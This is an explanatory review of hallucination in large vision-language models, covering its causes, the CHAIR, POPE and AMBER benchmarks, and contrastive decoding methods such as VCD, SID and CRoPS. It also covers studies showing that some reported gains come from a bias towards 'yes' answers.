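# Reducing hallucination in large vision-language models: training-free methods, fine-tuning and external verifiers compared

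## What hallucination in vision-language models is and how it is measured

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes an encoded image and text as input and answers in text. LVLMs caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and describe scenes for assistants and robots. They sometimes describe things that the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination. Most research on it concerns object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is not in the image. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes attribute errors, such as giving the wrong colour for a flower that is in the image, and relation errors, such as saying that bystanders are watching someone when they are not.

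### From image to words

Most LVLMs combine three parts. An image encoder, typically a version of CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), turns the image into a set of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the input format of a language model. The language model, or decoder, processes them alongside the text of the prompt. The parts differ greatly in size. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 0.4 billion parameters for the encoder and 7 billion for the decoder in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is still a standard test bed in 2026.

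Two connector designs are common. LLaVA and its relatives use a projection, a linear layer or small network that transforms the image vectors directly. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use a Q-Former, which uses learned query vectors to extract a fixed-length summary of the image. Bai and colleagues report a weakness in each: projected image vectors remain distinct from the word vectors around them, and the Q-Former's summary loses fine detail.

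The decoder writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a raw score that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, whereas sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

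The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change whether a model answers correctly. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) describe asking LLaVA-1.5 whether there was a cell phone in a photograph that had none. The model gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, a gap of about 2.3 between the two logits. Greedy decoding always answers this question correctly, while sampling gets it wrong about 9% of the time.

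### Why models name absent objects

One cause of hallucination is the language prior, the model's tendency to predict the words that usually come next in text, whatever the image shows. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found it in captioning systems that predate LVLMs. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a plate with no fork. A language model without access to the picture ranked "fork" first for the last word, while an image classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. LVLMs make the same kind of mistake. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model produced "seven" with or without the image.

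A related cause is that some objects often appear together. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) counted the objects that four LVLMs invented when describing images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human labels for 80 object categories. The ten most frequent COCO objects made up 42 to 55% of the invented objects. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables made up 56 to 66%. Models can also learn errors from their training data. LLaVA's developers used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write its training conversations from captions and bounding boxes. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that some of these conversations do not match the images.

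Models may also make too little use of the image as they write. Bai and colleagues describe how, as an answer gets longer, attention shifts from the image to the text already written. Wang and colleagues found hallucinated objects mostly in the middle and later parts of descriptions, which fits this explanation, although early mistakes that lead to later ones would produce the same pattern.

### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

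Whether a hallucination comes from the encoder or the decoder affects the choice of remedy. If the decoder overrides correct visual information, a different way of picking words might recover it, but no decoding rule can restore information that the encoder didn't pass on.

Ren and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to the decoder. They collected yes-or-no questions about object presence that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its CLIP encoder alone on them, by measuring how closely the image matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". CLIP reached 83.0% accuracy, with 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall. These figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions, so LLaVA's usual error was to miss a real object, and always answering "yes" would have been about 82% accurate. When the object was absent and LLaVA had said it was present, CLIP rejected it only about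 15% of the time. The test therefore gives little evidence that the encoder is not at fault for hallucination in the strict sense of reporting absent objects.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They compared LLaVA's next-token probabilities with those of its decoder given text alone, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so LLaVA's predictions were closer to the text-only predictions when it answered wrongly. However, a weak signal from the encoder could also cause this.

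*SDCD* (2026) attributes hallucination to encoders that rely on local texture when an object's overall structure is unclear, while *Watch Closely* (2025) attributes it to separate errors in the visual and language modules. Wang and colleagues found no consistent effect of decoder size. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters slightly raised the share of hallucinated objects in MiniGPT-4's descriptions and slightly lowered it in LLaVA-1.5's.

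Measurements inside the models suggest that correct information often reaches the decoder. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5 and could detect an object's presence from layer 8, before the mistaken "yes" emerged at about layer 12. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that when models were asked separately about objects they had hallucinated in captions, they answered "no" for 44 to 62% of them. They repeated the error for the rest, even without the caption to influence them, so neither component looks solely responsible.

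### CHAIR and coverage

The oldest of the standard measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions. It has two versions, and researchers increasingly report coverage (also called object recall) beside them:

- CHAIR-I = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions
- Coverage = real objects that the caption mentions ÷ all real objects in the annotations

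A script splits the caption into words, maps synonyms to COCO's 80 object categories ("player" becomes "person") and ignores words outside those categories. It counts an object as present if COCO's object labels or human-written captions for the image include it.

Rohrbach and colleagues scored the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. Suppose the photograph's annotations list four objects: person, cell phone, handbag and car. The original caption and three variants would then score as follows.

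| Caption | Objects counted | CHAIR-I | Hallucination present (for CHAIR-S) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | person, cell phone, bench | 1/3 = 0.33 | yes | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Without the bench | person, cell phone | 0/2 = 0 | no | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Only the woman | person | 0/1 = 0 | no | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Original plus handbag and car | person, cell phone, bench, handbag, car | 1/5 = 0.20 | yes | 4/4 = 1.00 |

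CHAIR gives the second and third captions the same perfect score, although the third also omits a correct object. The last caption still mentions the bench, yet its CHAIR-I is better than the original's because the added correct objects enlarge the denominator. For this reason, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, pair every CHAIR score with object recall. Readers value coverage differently. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted fuller captions or more reliable ones.

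The common CHAIR protocol, which *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows, uses 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set and allows up to 512 new tokens. Scores depend heavily on the prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 32.7% when they asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". CHAIR scores from papers with different prompts or length limits are therefore not comparable. The word-matching rules, which were written for short captions, also add counting errors.

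### POPE and the share of yes answers

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid these problems. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in three increasingly difficult settings: random objects, popular objects that are frequent in the dataset, and adversarial objects that often occur with the ones in the picture. The original version had six questions about each of 500 COCO images in each setting. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the version now in use adds images from the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets, for 27,000 questions in all.

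POPE reports accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). Both scores depend on how readily a model says yes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones. It becomes more willing to say yes, while its ability to tell present objects from absent ones stays roughly constant.

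| "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Share of yes | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 40% | 86% | 84.4 |
| 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% | 90.0 |
| 49 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 65% | 83% | 85.2 |
| 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 50% | 66.7 |

Between the first and second rows, accuracy rises by four points while false claims about absent objects more than double. A higher POPE score can thus accompany more hallucination, and Yin and colleagues observed real scores rising or falling with the share of "yes" answers in this way. Li and colleagues found that an early LVLM, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial settings and got exactly the F1 in the bottom row.

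### AMBER and MMHal-Bench

AMBER, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, scores both descriptions and yes-or-no answers on 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object. It reports four metrics for descriptions. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, calculated for each response and then averaged. Cover is the share of an image's annotated objects that the response mentions. Hal is the share of responses that contain any hallucination. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image and that annotators had listed as likely for a model to hallucinate.

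The scores need to be read together because they can rank models differently. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%), and it covered more of the scene (67.1% against 49.4%). When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, both coverage and hallucination rose with length. The overall AMBER score averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 on the yes-or-no questions. Unlike POPE's F1, this one treats "no" as the positive class.

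MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, instead uses 96 open questions, chosen because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. They cover eight question types and twelve object topics. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when there is no jam. A text-only GPT-4 grades each response against a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. In one check, its grades matched those of human judges in 94% of cases. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. Because the benchmark is so small, changing one verdict moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

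### What the tests leave out

CHAIR and POPE test only whether objects exist. CHAIR does not penalise a caption that calls a red car blue or puts a cup under a table instead of on it. It also misses an invented lamp, because lamps are not among COCO's 80 categories. AMBER has a much wider vocabulary, but it tests attributes and relations only through yes-or-no questions, and its relation questions cover only whether two objects are in direct contact. MMHal-Bench includes open questions about colour, number and position, but it is small and depends on a grader.

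These gaps are in areas where models are weaker. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 83.3 for existence, 64.6 for attributes and 65.6 for relations. A method that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the others. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies internal components that, when suppressed, cut object hallucination by up to 76%. The same components were involved in relation errors but not in attribute errors.

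### Three families of remedy

Training-free methods change how a trained model computes or picks its words, without gradient training. They may adjust the logits, attention or internal activations while the model runs, or edit its weights directly. They need access to the model's internals, and many need extra computation for every answer.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on faithful descriptions or on pairs of better and worse answers. It requires data, a training run and weights the developer can update. The fine-tuned model usually takes no more compute to run than the original.

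External verifiers check and correct an LVLM's output without changing the model. An object detector, a segmentation model or another LVLM checks the claims in an answer, and the system then removes or rewrites those that fail. Because a verifier can work from just the image and the finished text, it can be used with closed models that are only accessible online. However, this approach requires additional models, and their mistakes can affect the corrected answer.

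The labels "training-free", "fine-tuning" and "external verifier" overlap. Woodpecker, a five-stage correction pipeline, depends on separate language and vision models, yet its developers call it training-free because it doesn't retrain the LVLM. Ren and colleagues use the same term for a method that needs no outside model. Some fine-tuning projects use detectors to build or filter their training data, so the checking happens before deployment instead of at every answer. *CLOSE* is even harder to classify because the LVLM checks its own objects during generation with the help of a small classifier on its activations. What a method requires during training and answering is a better guide to its resource use than its label is.

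## Contrastive decoding: subtracting what the model would say without seeing properly

Contrastive decoding methods need no training. They run the model twice for each token, once normally and once under conditions that make hallucination more likely, then subtract the second run's logits from the first's. This should lower the scores of words the model would have produced whatever the image shows. The idea comes from text-only language models. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) describes earlier versions that contrast an "expert" model with an "anti-expert" to make text less toxic, or contrast one model's predictions with and without a supporting passage.

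*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), an early adaptation of contrastive decoding to LVLMs. Leng, Zhang and colleagues showed a model a picture containing a black banana and gradually added noise. The probability of "black" fell, while the usual banana colours, "yellow" and "green", became more likely. Noise also made models hallucinate more of the objects that are frequent in COCO or often appear with dining tables. A noised image therefore looked like an easy way to bring out the language prior so that it could be subtracted.

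### How VCD picks a token

1. Add random (Gaussian) noise to the image in many small steps. Leng and colleagues used 999 steps for POPE and 500 for their other tests.
2. Run the model on the original image, the prompt and the tokens written so far, to get the normal logits.
3. Run it again with the noised image and everything else unchanged, to get the weakened logits.
4. Combine the two sets of logits with the formula below.
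5. Discard every token that fails the plausibility constraint, apply softmax to the rest and pick a token.
6. Add that token to the text in both runs and return to step 2.

The formula is:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × weakened logit

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and Leng and colleagues used 1. The formula is equivalent to adding α times the difference between the two logits to the normal logit, so each token's logit rises by α times the amount it fell when noise was added to the image.

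On its own, this rule can promote nonsense. Suppose "giraffe" has a normal logit of −2 and a weakened logit of −12. With α = 1, its adjusted logit is 2 × (−2) + 12 = 8, which could be higher than those of sensible words, at around 5. The plausibility constraint prevents this by keeping a token only if its probability in the normal run is at least β times that of the top token. With the original setting of β = 0.1, a token's normal logit must be within about 2.3 (ln 10) of the highest one.

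This cut-off can change answers even without the subtraction. In the cell-phone example from the previous section, the wrong answer, "yes", has a probability of 8.8%, just below the 9.1% threshold. The cut-off removes it, so random sampling always gives the correct "no". Yin and colleagues argue that VCD's gains come from such side effects rather than from correcting hallucination.

Other tests show how much VCD depends on the constraint. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, removed it while sampling from LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random setting. VCD's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.3%, below the 84.9% of ordinary sampling. Leng and colleagues varied both constants on four tasks from MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Changing α between 0.25 and 1 kept the total score between 578 and 592, but raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it from 592 to 635.

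### A subtraction that helps and one that hurts

Suppose a model describing a plate of food must choose between "fork", which is not in the picture, and "bowl", which is. Its normal logits are 5.0 for "fork" and 4.6 for "bowl", so it favours the hallucination. The table shows the results of VCD with α = 1 for two hypothetical noised runs. The probabilities are calculated over these two words only, and both words pass the plausibility constraint.

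| Case | Word | Normal logit | Weakened logit | Adjusted logit | Probability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fork (absent) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 60% → 27% |
| A | bowl (present) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 40% → 73% |
| B | fork (absent) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 60% → 80% |
| B | bowl (present) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 40% → 20% |

In case A, "fork" comes from the language prior, so noise hardly affects it. "Bowl" loses 1.6 because the model was relying on the image for it. The subtraction puts "bowl" first, so greedy decoding no longer hallucinates "fork", but sampling still would about a quarter of the time.

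In case B, the model has misread a detail in the image, perhaps the handle of a spoon. Noise hides that detail, so "fork" loses 1.4. "Bowl" loses only 0.4, because the bowl is large enough to recognise through the noise or because bowls are likely on a dining table. Here VCD strengthens the hallucination, because it favours whichever word depends more on the clean image, even when that word comes from misreading the image.

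Huo and colleagues found that one of the conditions for case B is common. When they gave models only the noised image or a misleading instruction, the correct token usually remained the most probable, so subtraction did little to raise it. In their tests of LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, VCD lowered POPE accuracy from 88.8% to 87.8% in the random setting and raised it from 79.3% to 80.9% in the adversarial setting. This fits the theory reasonably well, since adversarial questions ask about the objects that a language prior would suggest.

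### VCD's original results

The original experiments, from November 2023, used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, with language models of about 7 billion parameters. The main baseline was direct sampling, which is weaker than greedy decoding on yes-or-no questions. VCD improved accuracy in every POPE setting, by up to 5.8 percentage points. The table gives the adversarial results on COCO images. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because half the questions concern absent objects.

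| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3% → 84.3% | 72.6% → 82.1% | 8.1% → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8% → 79.6% | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.3% → 20.3% |

Only InstructBLIP hallucinated less in the strict sense. The other two models recognised more real objects but also accepted more absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern when Leng and colleagues used greedy decoding in the random setting. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points, from 87.1% to 88.5%, compared with 4.4 points under sampling, while false "yes" answers rose from about 2% to 8%.

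On the four MME tasks (existence, count, position and colour), InstructBLIP's total rose from 380 to 448, LLaVA-1.5's from 565 to 605 and Qwen-VL's from 587 to 597. Position scores fell slightly for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. To test open-ended answers, Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V grade responses on LLaVA-Bench, which has only 24 images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10 and its detail rating from 3.5 to 3.9.

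### Other ways to weaken the second run

Later methods mostly keep VCD's subtraction and constraint but change the input to the second run. The simplest change is to remove the image, as M3ID does. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also describes HALC, which contrasts pairs of differently sized views of the image.

Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) alters the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. They designed ICD mainly for models like InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former reads the instruction while extracting image features, so the added phrase also degrades the visual information. ICD subtracts λ times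 the logit produced with this phrase from the normal logit. For greedy decoding, this ranks tokens exactly as VCD's formula does when λ = α/(1 + α), so VCD's α of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

ICD raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 75.8% to 80.9%, compared with 79.6% for VCD. On the four MME tasks, Wang, Pan and colleagues reported 338 for ordinary decoding, 367 for VCD and 427 for ICD. But VCD scored 448 with the same model in its own paper, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which experiments one uses. Huo and colleagues also noticed that models given the disturbing instruction often refuse to answer in open-ended tasks. The second run then contains a refusal, and subtracting it does little to reduce invented objects.

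Huo and colleagues' own method, Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), weakens the image inside the decoder. It selects image tokens by their attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to computing the current one. The second run processes the whole image in the first few layers (three for LLaVA-1.5, five for InstructBLIP), then keeps only the 10% of image tokens with the lowest attention weights, making a new selection for every word. The remaining tokens are meant to provide enough context to suggest objects that plausibly appear alongside the real ones, but not to show the real ones. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, SID reduced CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 44.2%, compared with 46.8% for VCD. It also depended much less on the constraint, losing 1.6 points in the POPE test where VCD lost 4.4.

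AvisC does nearly the opposite. In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) observed that LVLMs concentrate attention on a few image tokens even when the image is uniform. They call these "blind tokens". AvisC selects the layers that attend most to the image, averages the attention each image token receives there and marks the tokens whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The second run keeps the marked tokens and sets all the others to zero. AvisC also subtracts more strongly, with an α of 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP. On the MME tasks, it raised LLaVA-1.5's total from 509 to 528 and InstructBLIP's from 442 to 474. However, counting got worse in both models, and the gains were about equal to or smaller than the variation between runs.

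AvisC and SID rest on conflicting evidence about attention. For AvisC, Woo and colleagues found that removing the most-attended image tokens barely changed the model's predictions, whereas removing the others often left it near 50:50 between "yes" and "no". For SID, Huo and colleagues found that keeping only the most-attended tokens preserved most of the model's ability, while keeping only the least-attended ones gave nearly 50% accuracy. The two groups measured attention in different layers and removed tokens at different points, which may explain the disagreement. Still, both methods improve results while selecting opposite tokens, so the improvements are weak support for either account of where hallucinations come from.

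### CRoPS: a second subtraction for long answers

All these methods need the two runs to differ. If the logits are identical, the formula just returns the normal logits. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much removing the image changed the next-token probabilities, and found that the change shrank sharply as a description grew longer. By then the model is working mostly from its own text, so contrasting it with an image-free run has the least effect late in the answer, where hallucinations tend to be most common.

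CRoPS adds a second weakened run to deal with this. The first is similar to SID's. The second has no image and also loses the most-attended text tokens, including words the model has already written, so it remains different from the normal run. The combined formula, written with log-probabilities, is:

adjusted = (1 + α₁ + α₂) × normal − α₁ × first weakened − α₂ × second weakened

The weight α₁ is constant. The weight α₂ equals e^(γt) − 1 at token number *t*, so it starts at zero and grows as the answer gets longer, at a rate set by γ. CRoPS keeps a plausibility constraint.

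With LLaVA-1.5 7B, CRoPS lowered CHAIR-S from 57.0% to 39.5%, while VCD reached 53.3% and SID 48.9% in the same tests. Combining the weakened runs of M3ID and SID gave 45.1%, so removing text seems to reduce hallucination further. The 57.0% baseline again comes from sampling. Beam search, which follows several candidate texts and returns the most probable, reached 50.7% without contrastive decoding. CRoPS's improvement over beam search is about 11 points instead of 17.5, which is still large.

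### Moving the subtraction into attention

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, object to subtracting logits at all. A model shown a noised image still correctly assigns high scores to words needed for grammar, such as "the" and "of", which the subtraction then penalises. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, VCD reduced BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, from 0.094 to 0.054. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B fared worse under VCD, giving malformed answers, such as endless loops of non-English tokens, to 12.8% of POPE questions and 69.2% of MME questions.

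Their alternative, attention contrastive decoding (ACD), still makes a normal and a weakened run but compares their attention weights in every layer. Where a position receives more attention in the normal run, ACD multiplies its normal weight by 1 + α. Where it receives more in the weakened run, ACD also multiplies the normal weight by 1 + α but then subtracts α times the weakened weight. With α = 1, a normal weight of 0.30 and a weakened weight of 0.10 give 0.60, while 0.05 and 0.20 give −0.10. Unlike ordinary attention weights, the results can be negative and need not add up to one. The model then computes its logits from the altered attention and picks a token without further subtraction or a plausibility constraint.

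On 500 COCO images, the positions that ACD only amplifies had 74% of their attention on real objects and 12.5% on regions linked to hallucinations. For the positions it suppresses, the figures were 19% and 61%. ACD also restored BLEU-4 to 0.096 on LLaVA-1.5 and produced no malformed answers on Qwen3-VL-8B.

The table compares ordinary sampling with each of the 2026 methods. ACD uses VCD's noised image here.

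| Method and model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoPS, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.0% → 39.5% | 17.0% → 10.2% | 75.0% → 76.3% |
| CRoPS, LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 37.4% → 33.2% | 8.9% → 8.1% | 66.3% → 66.2% |
| CRoPS, Qwen2-VL 7B | 33.2% → 26.9% | 8.0% → 6.9% | 68.1% → 67.4% |
| ACD, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.1% → 51.0% | 18.5% → 14.3% | 73.4% → 78.3% |
| ACD, Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.2% → 20.8% | 8.4% → 7.3% | 47.2% → 49.1% |

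CRoPS removes far more hallucination from LLaVA-1.5's captions, but its advantage narrows on the newer models, which already hallucinate less. ACD mainly improves the text and somewhat increases coverage. It does not eliminate VCD's bias towards answering "yes". On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 72.7% with ordinary sampling to 87.1% with ACD, while its precision fell from 83.1% to 74.8% and its accuracy from 78.9% to 77.2%.

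## Three tests of whether contrastive decoding corrects hallucination

VCD can raise a model's benchmark scores while making it wrongly confirm more absent objects, so its gains may not come from correcting hallucinations. Three studies investigated where the gains come from. Yin and colleagues compared contrastive methods with sham methods that merely favour "yes". Bendre and colleagues (July 2026) measured what the contrastive subtraction does inside the model. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured whether the subtraction favours objects in the image over absent ones.

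Yin's and Bendre's groups both conclude that contrastive decoding does not mitigate hallucination. Chen, Li and colleagues found that three of the four methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5 7B usually push in the right direction. The studies measure different quantities, and *CONCOR* has no greedy-decoding baseline, so the findings conflict less than they appear to.

### A shift towards "yes"

The table shows Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding on two sets of POPE questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

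| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On both sets, VCD made the model recognise more real objects but also accept more absent ones. This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already said "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues also tested both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on all three settings of A-OKVQA and GQA, and VCD lowered accuracy in all twelve cases.

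Answers shift towards "yes" because the weakened run leans towards "no", and subtracting it favours "yes" whether or not the object is there. When Yin and colleagues used the noised image alone on the random COCO questions, the model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time and was right 76.7% of the time. These figures imply that it recognised only 55% of the real objects and accepted about 1.5% of absent ones, slightly fewer than with the clean image. Noise therefore made the model overlook objects rather than invent them. In another example, LLaVA-1.5 counted four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

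### Sham methods and the plausibility constraint

If pushing a model towards "yes" is enough to raise POPE scores, a method that does only that should raise them too. Yin and colleagues built two such methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. The table gives accuracy on COCO for LLaVA-1.5 7B under greedy decoding, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

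| Setting | Greedy | VCD | SID | Added prompt | Forced "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% (39.2%) | 88.6% (46.4%) | 87.9% (42.4%) | 87.6% (40.2%) | 89.6% (44.2%) |
| Popular | 85.8% (40.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 85.1% (45.1%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 87.3% (46.5%) |
| Adversarial | 83.6% (42.6%) | 81.9% (53.1%) | 82.3% (47.9%) | 83.7% (44.0%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Answering "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" were close in probability beat VCD in all three settings, and did so again on LLaVA-1.5 13B and Qwen-VL. The sham methods show that a POPE gain of this size is not evidence that a method uses the image better, although equal scores do not prove that two methods work the same way.

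VCD can also reduce accuracy even as it corrects the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. On the random GQA questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5 13B's share of "yes" answers from 45.1% to 49.7%, which is almost exactly right. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1% because false "yes" answers doubled from about 6% to 12%, while correct "yes" answers rose by only about three points.

Under random sampling, the plausibility constraint offers another explanation, because it makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. To measure its share of the gain, Yin and colleagues applied it to ordinary sampling without any subtraction. These are their accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

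| Questions | Sampling | Constraint alone | VCD with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| GQA, popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| COCO, random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| COCO, popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial GQA questions. On the adversarial COCO questions, the constraint alone produces a larger gain than VCD. It accounts for only about half of VCD's gain on the popular COCO questions and slightly less than half on the random ones. The shift towards "yes" could explain the rest, since the model answers "yes" too rarely on COCO. ICD's results with this model were identical to those of the constraint alone, to the last decimal, in all six COCO and A-OKVQA settings. Either the misleading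 instruction had almost no effect or the tables contain a copying error.

Results on benchmarks other than POPE were no more favourable. Under greedy decoding, VCD lowered the score on MME's perception tasks from 1,475 to 1,390. It also raised CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4%, while SID raised it to 24.9%. Huo and colleagues had found that SID lowered CHAIR-S, but their baseline was more than twice as high. Yin and colleagues probably tested shorter captions, which may explain part of the difference.

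### Looking for a hallucination signal inside the model

The sham methods show that contrastive decoding can score well without correcting hallucination, but they don't show whether it also corrects some hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues tested this directly by measuring whether the subtraction treats a hallucinated "yes" differently from a correct one, as a real correction must.

They defined the margin as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The effect of the subtraction on an answer is then:

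- contrastive shift = margin in the normal run − margin in the weakened run
- adjusted margin = normal margin + α × contrastive shift

They used LLaVA-1.5 7B and 9,000 POPE questions on COCO images. They applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations (the logit lens) to follow the margin through the network. They analyzed the questions that the model answered "yes". The model was correct on 3,453 of these and hallucinated on about 260.

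Their main measure is a selectivity AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push away from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer does. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the shift is unrelated to hallucination. At the output layer, with α = 1, the results were:

| Method | Selectivity AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated "yes" | Mean shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
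|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and VCD strengthened almost every hallucination. SID's shift contains some information about which answers are wrong, because it is weaker for hallucinations than for correct answers, but it pushes both towards "yes". ICD usually pushes hallucinations in the right direction, but its average shift of 0.17 rarely changes an answer because the median margin was 3.16.

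A result near chance could also come from an insensitive test. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from a classifier's estimate of whether each object was present. This shift reached an AUC of about 0.89. They then added small amounts of this selective shift to the real ones. The test could detect amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' own average shifts, so it would probably have detected a useful correction.

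Contrastive decoding lacks selectivity because the weakened runs still carry much of the information about which objects are present, and information they share with the normal run largely cancels in the subtraction. A classifier reading the weakened runs' activations could separate present from absent objects with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD, which leaves the image intact.

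Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive shift with a constant, adding 0.84 to the margin for every question. This is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever its probability exceeds about 30%, instead of 50%. Accuracy rose from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, compared with 85.0% for both VCD and ICD and 85.9% for SID.

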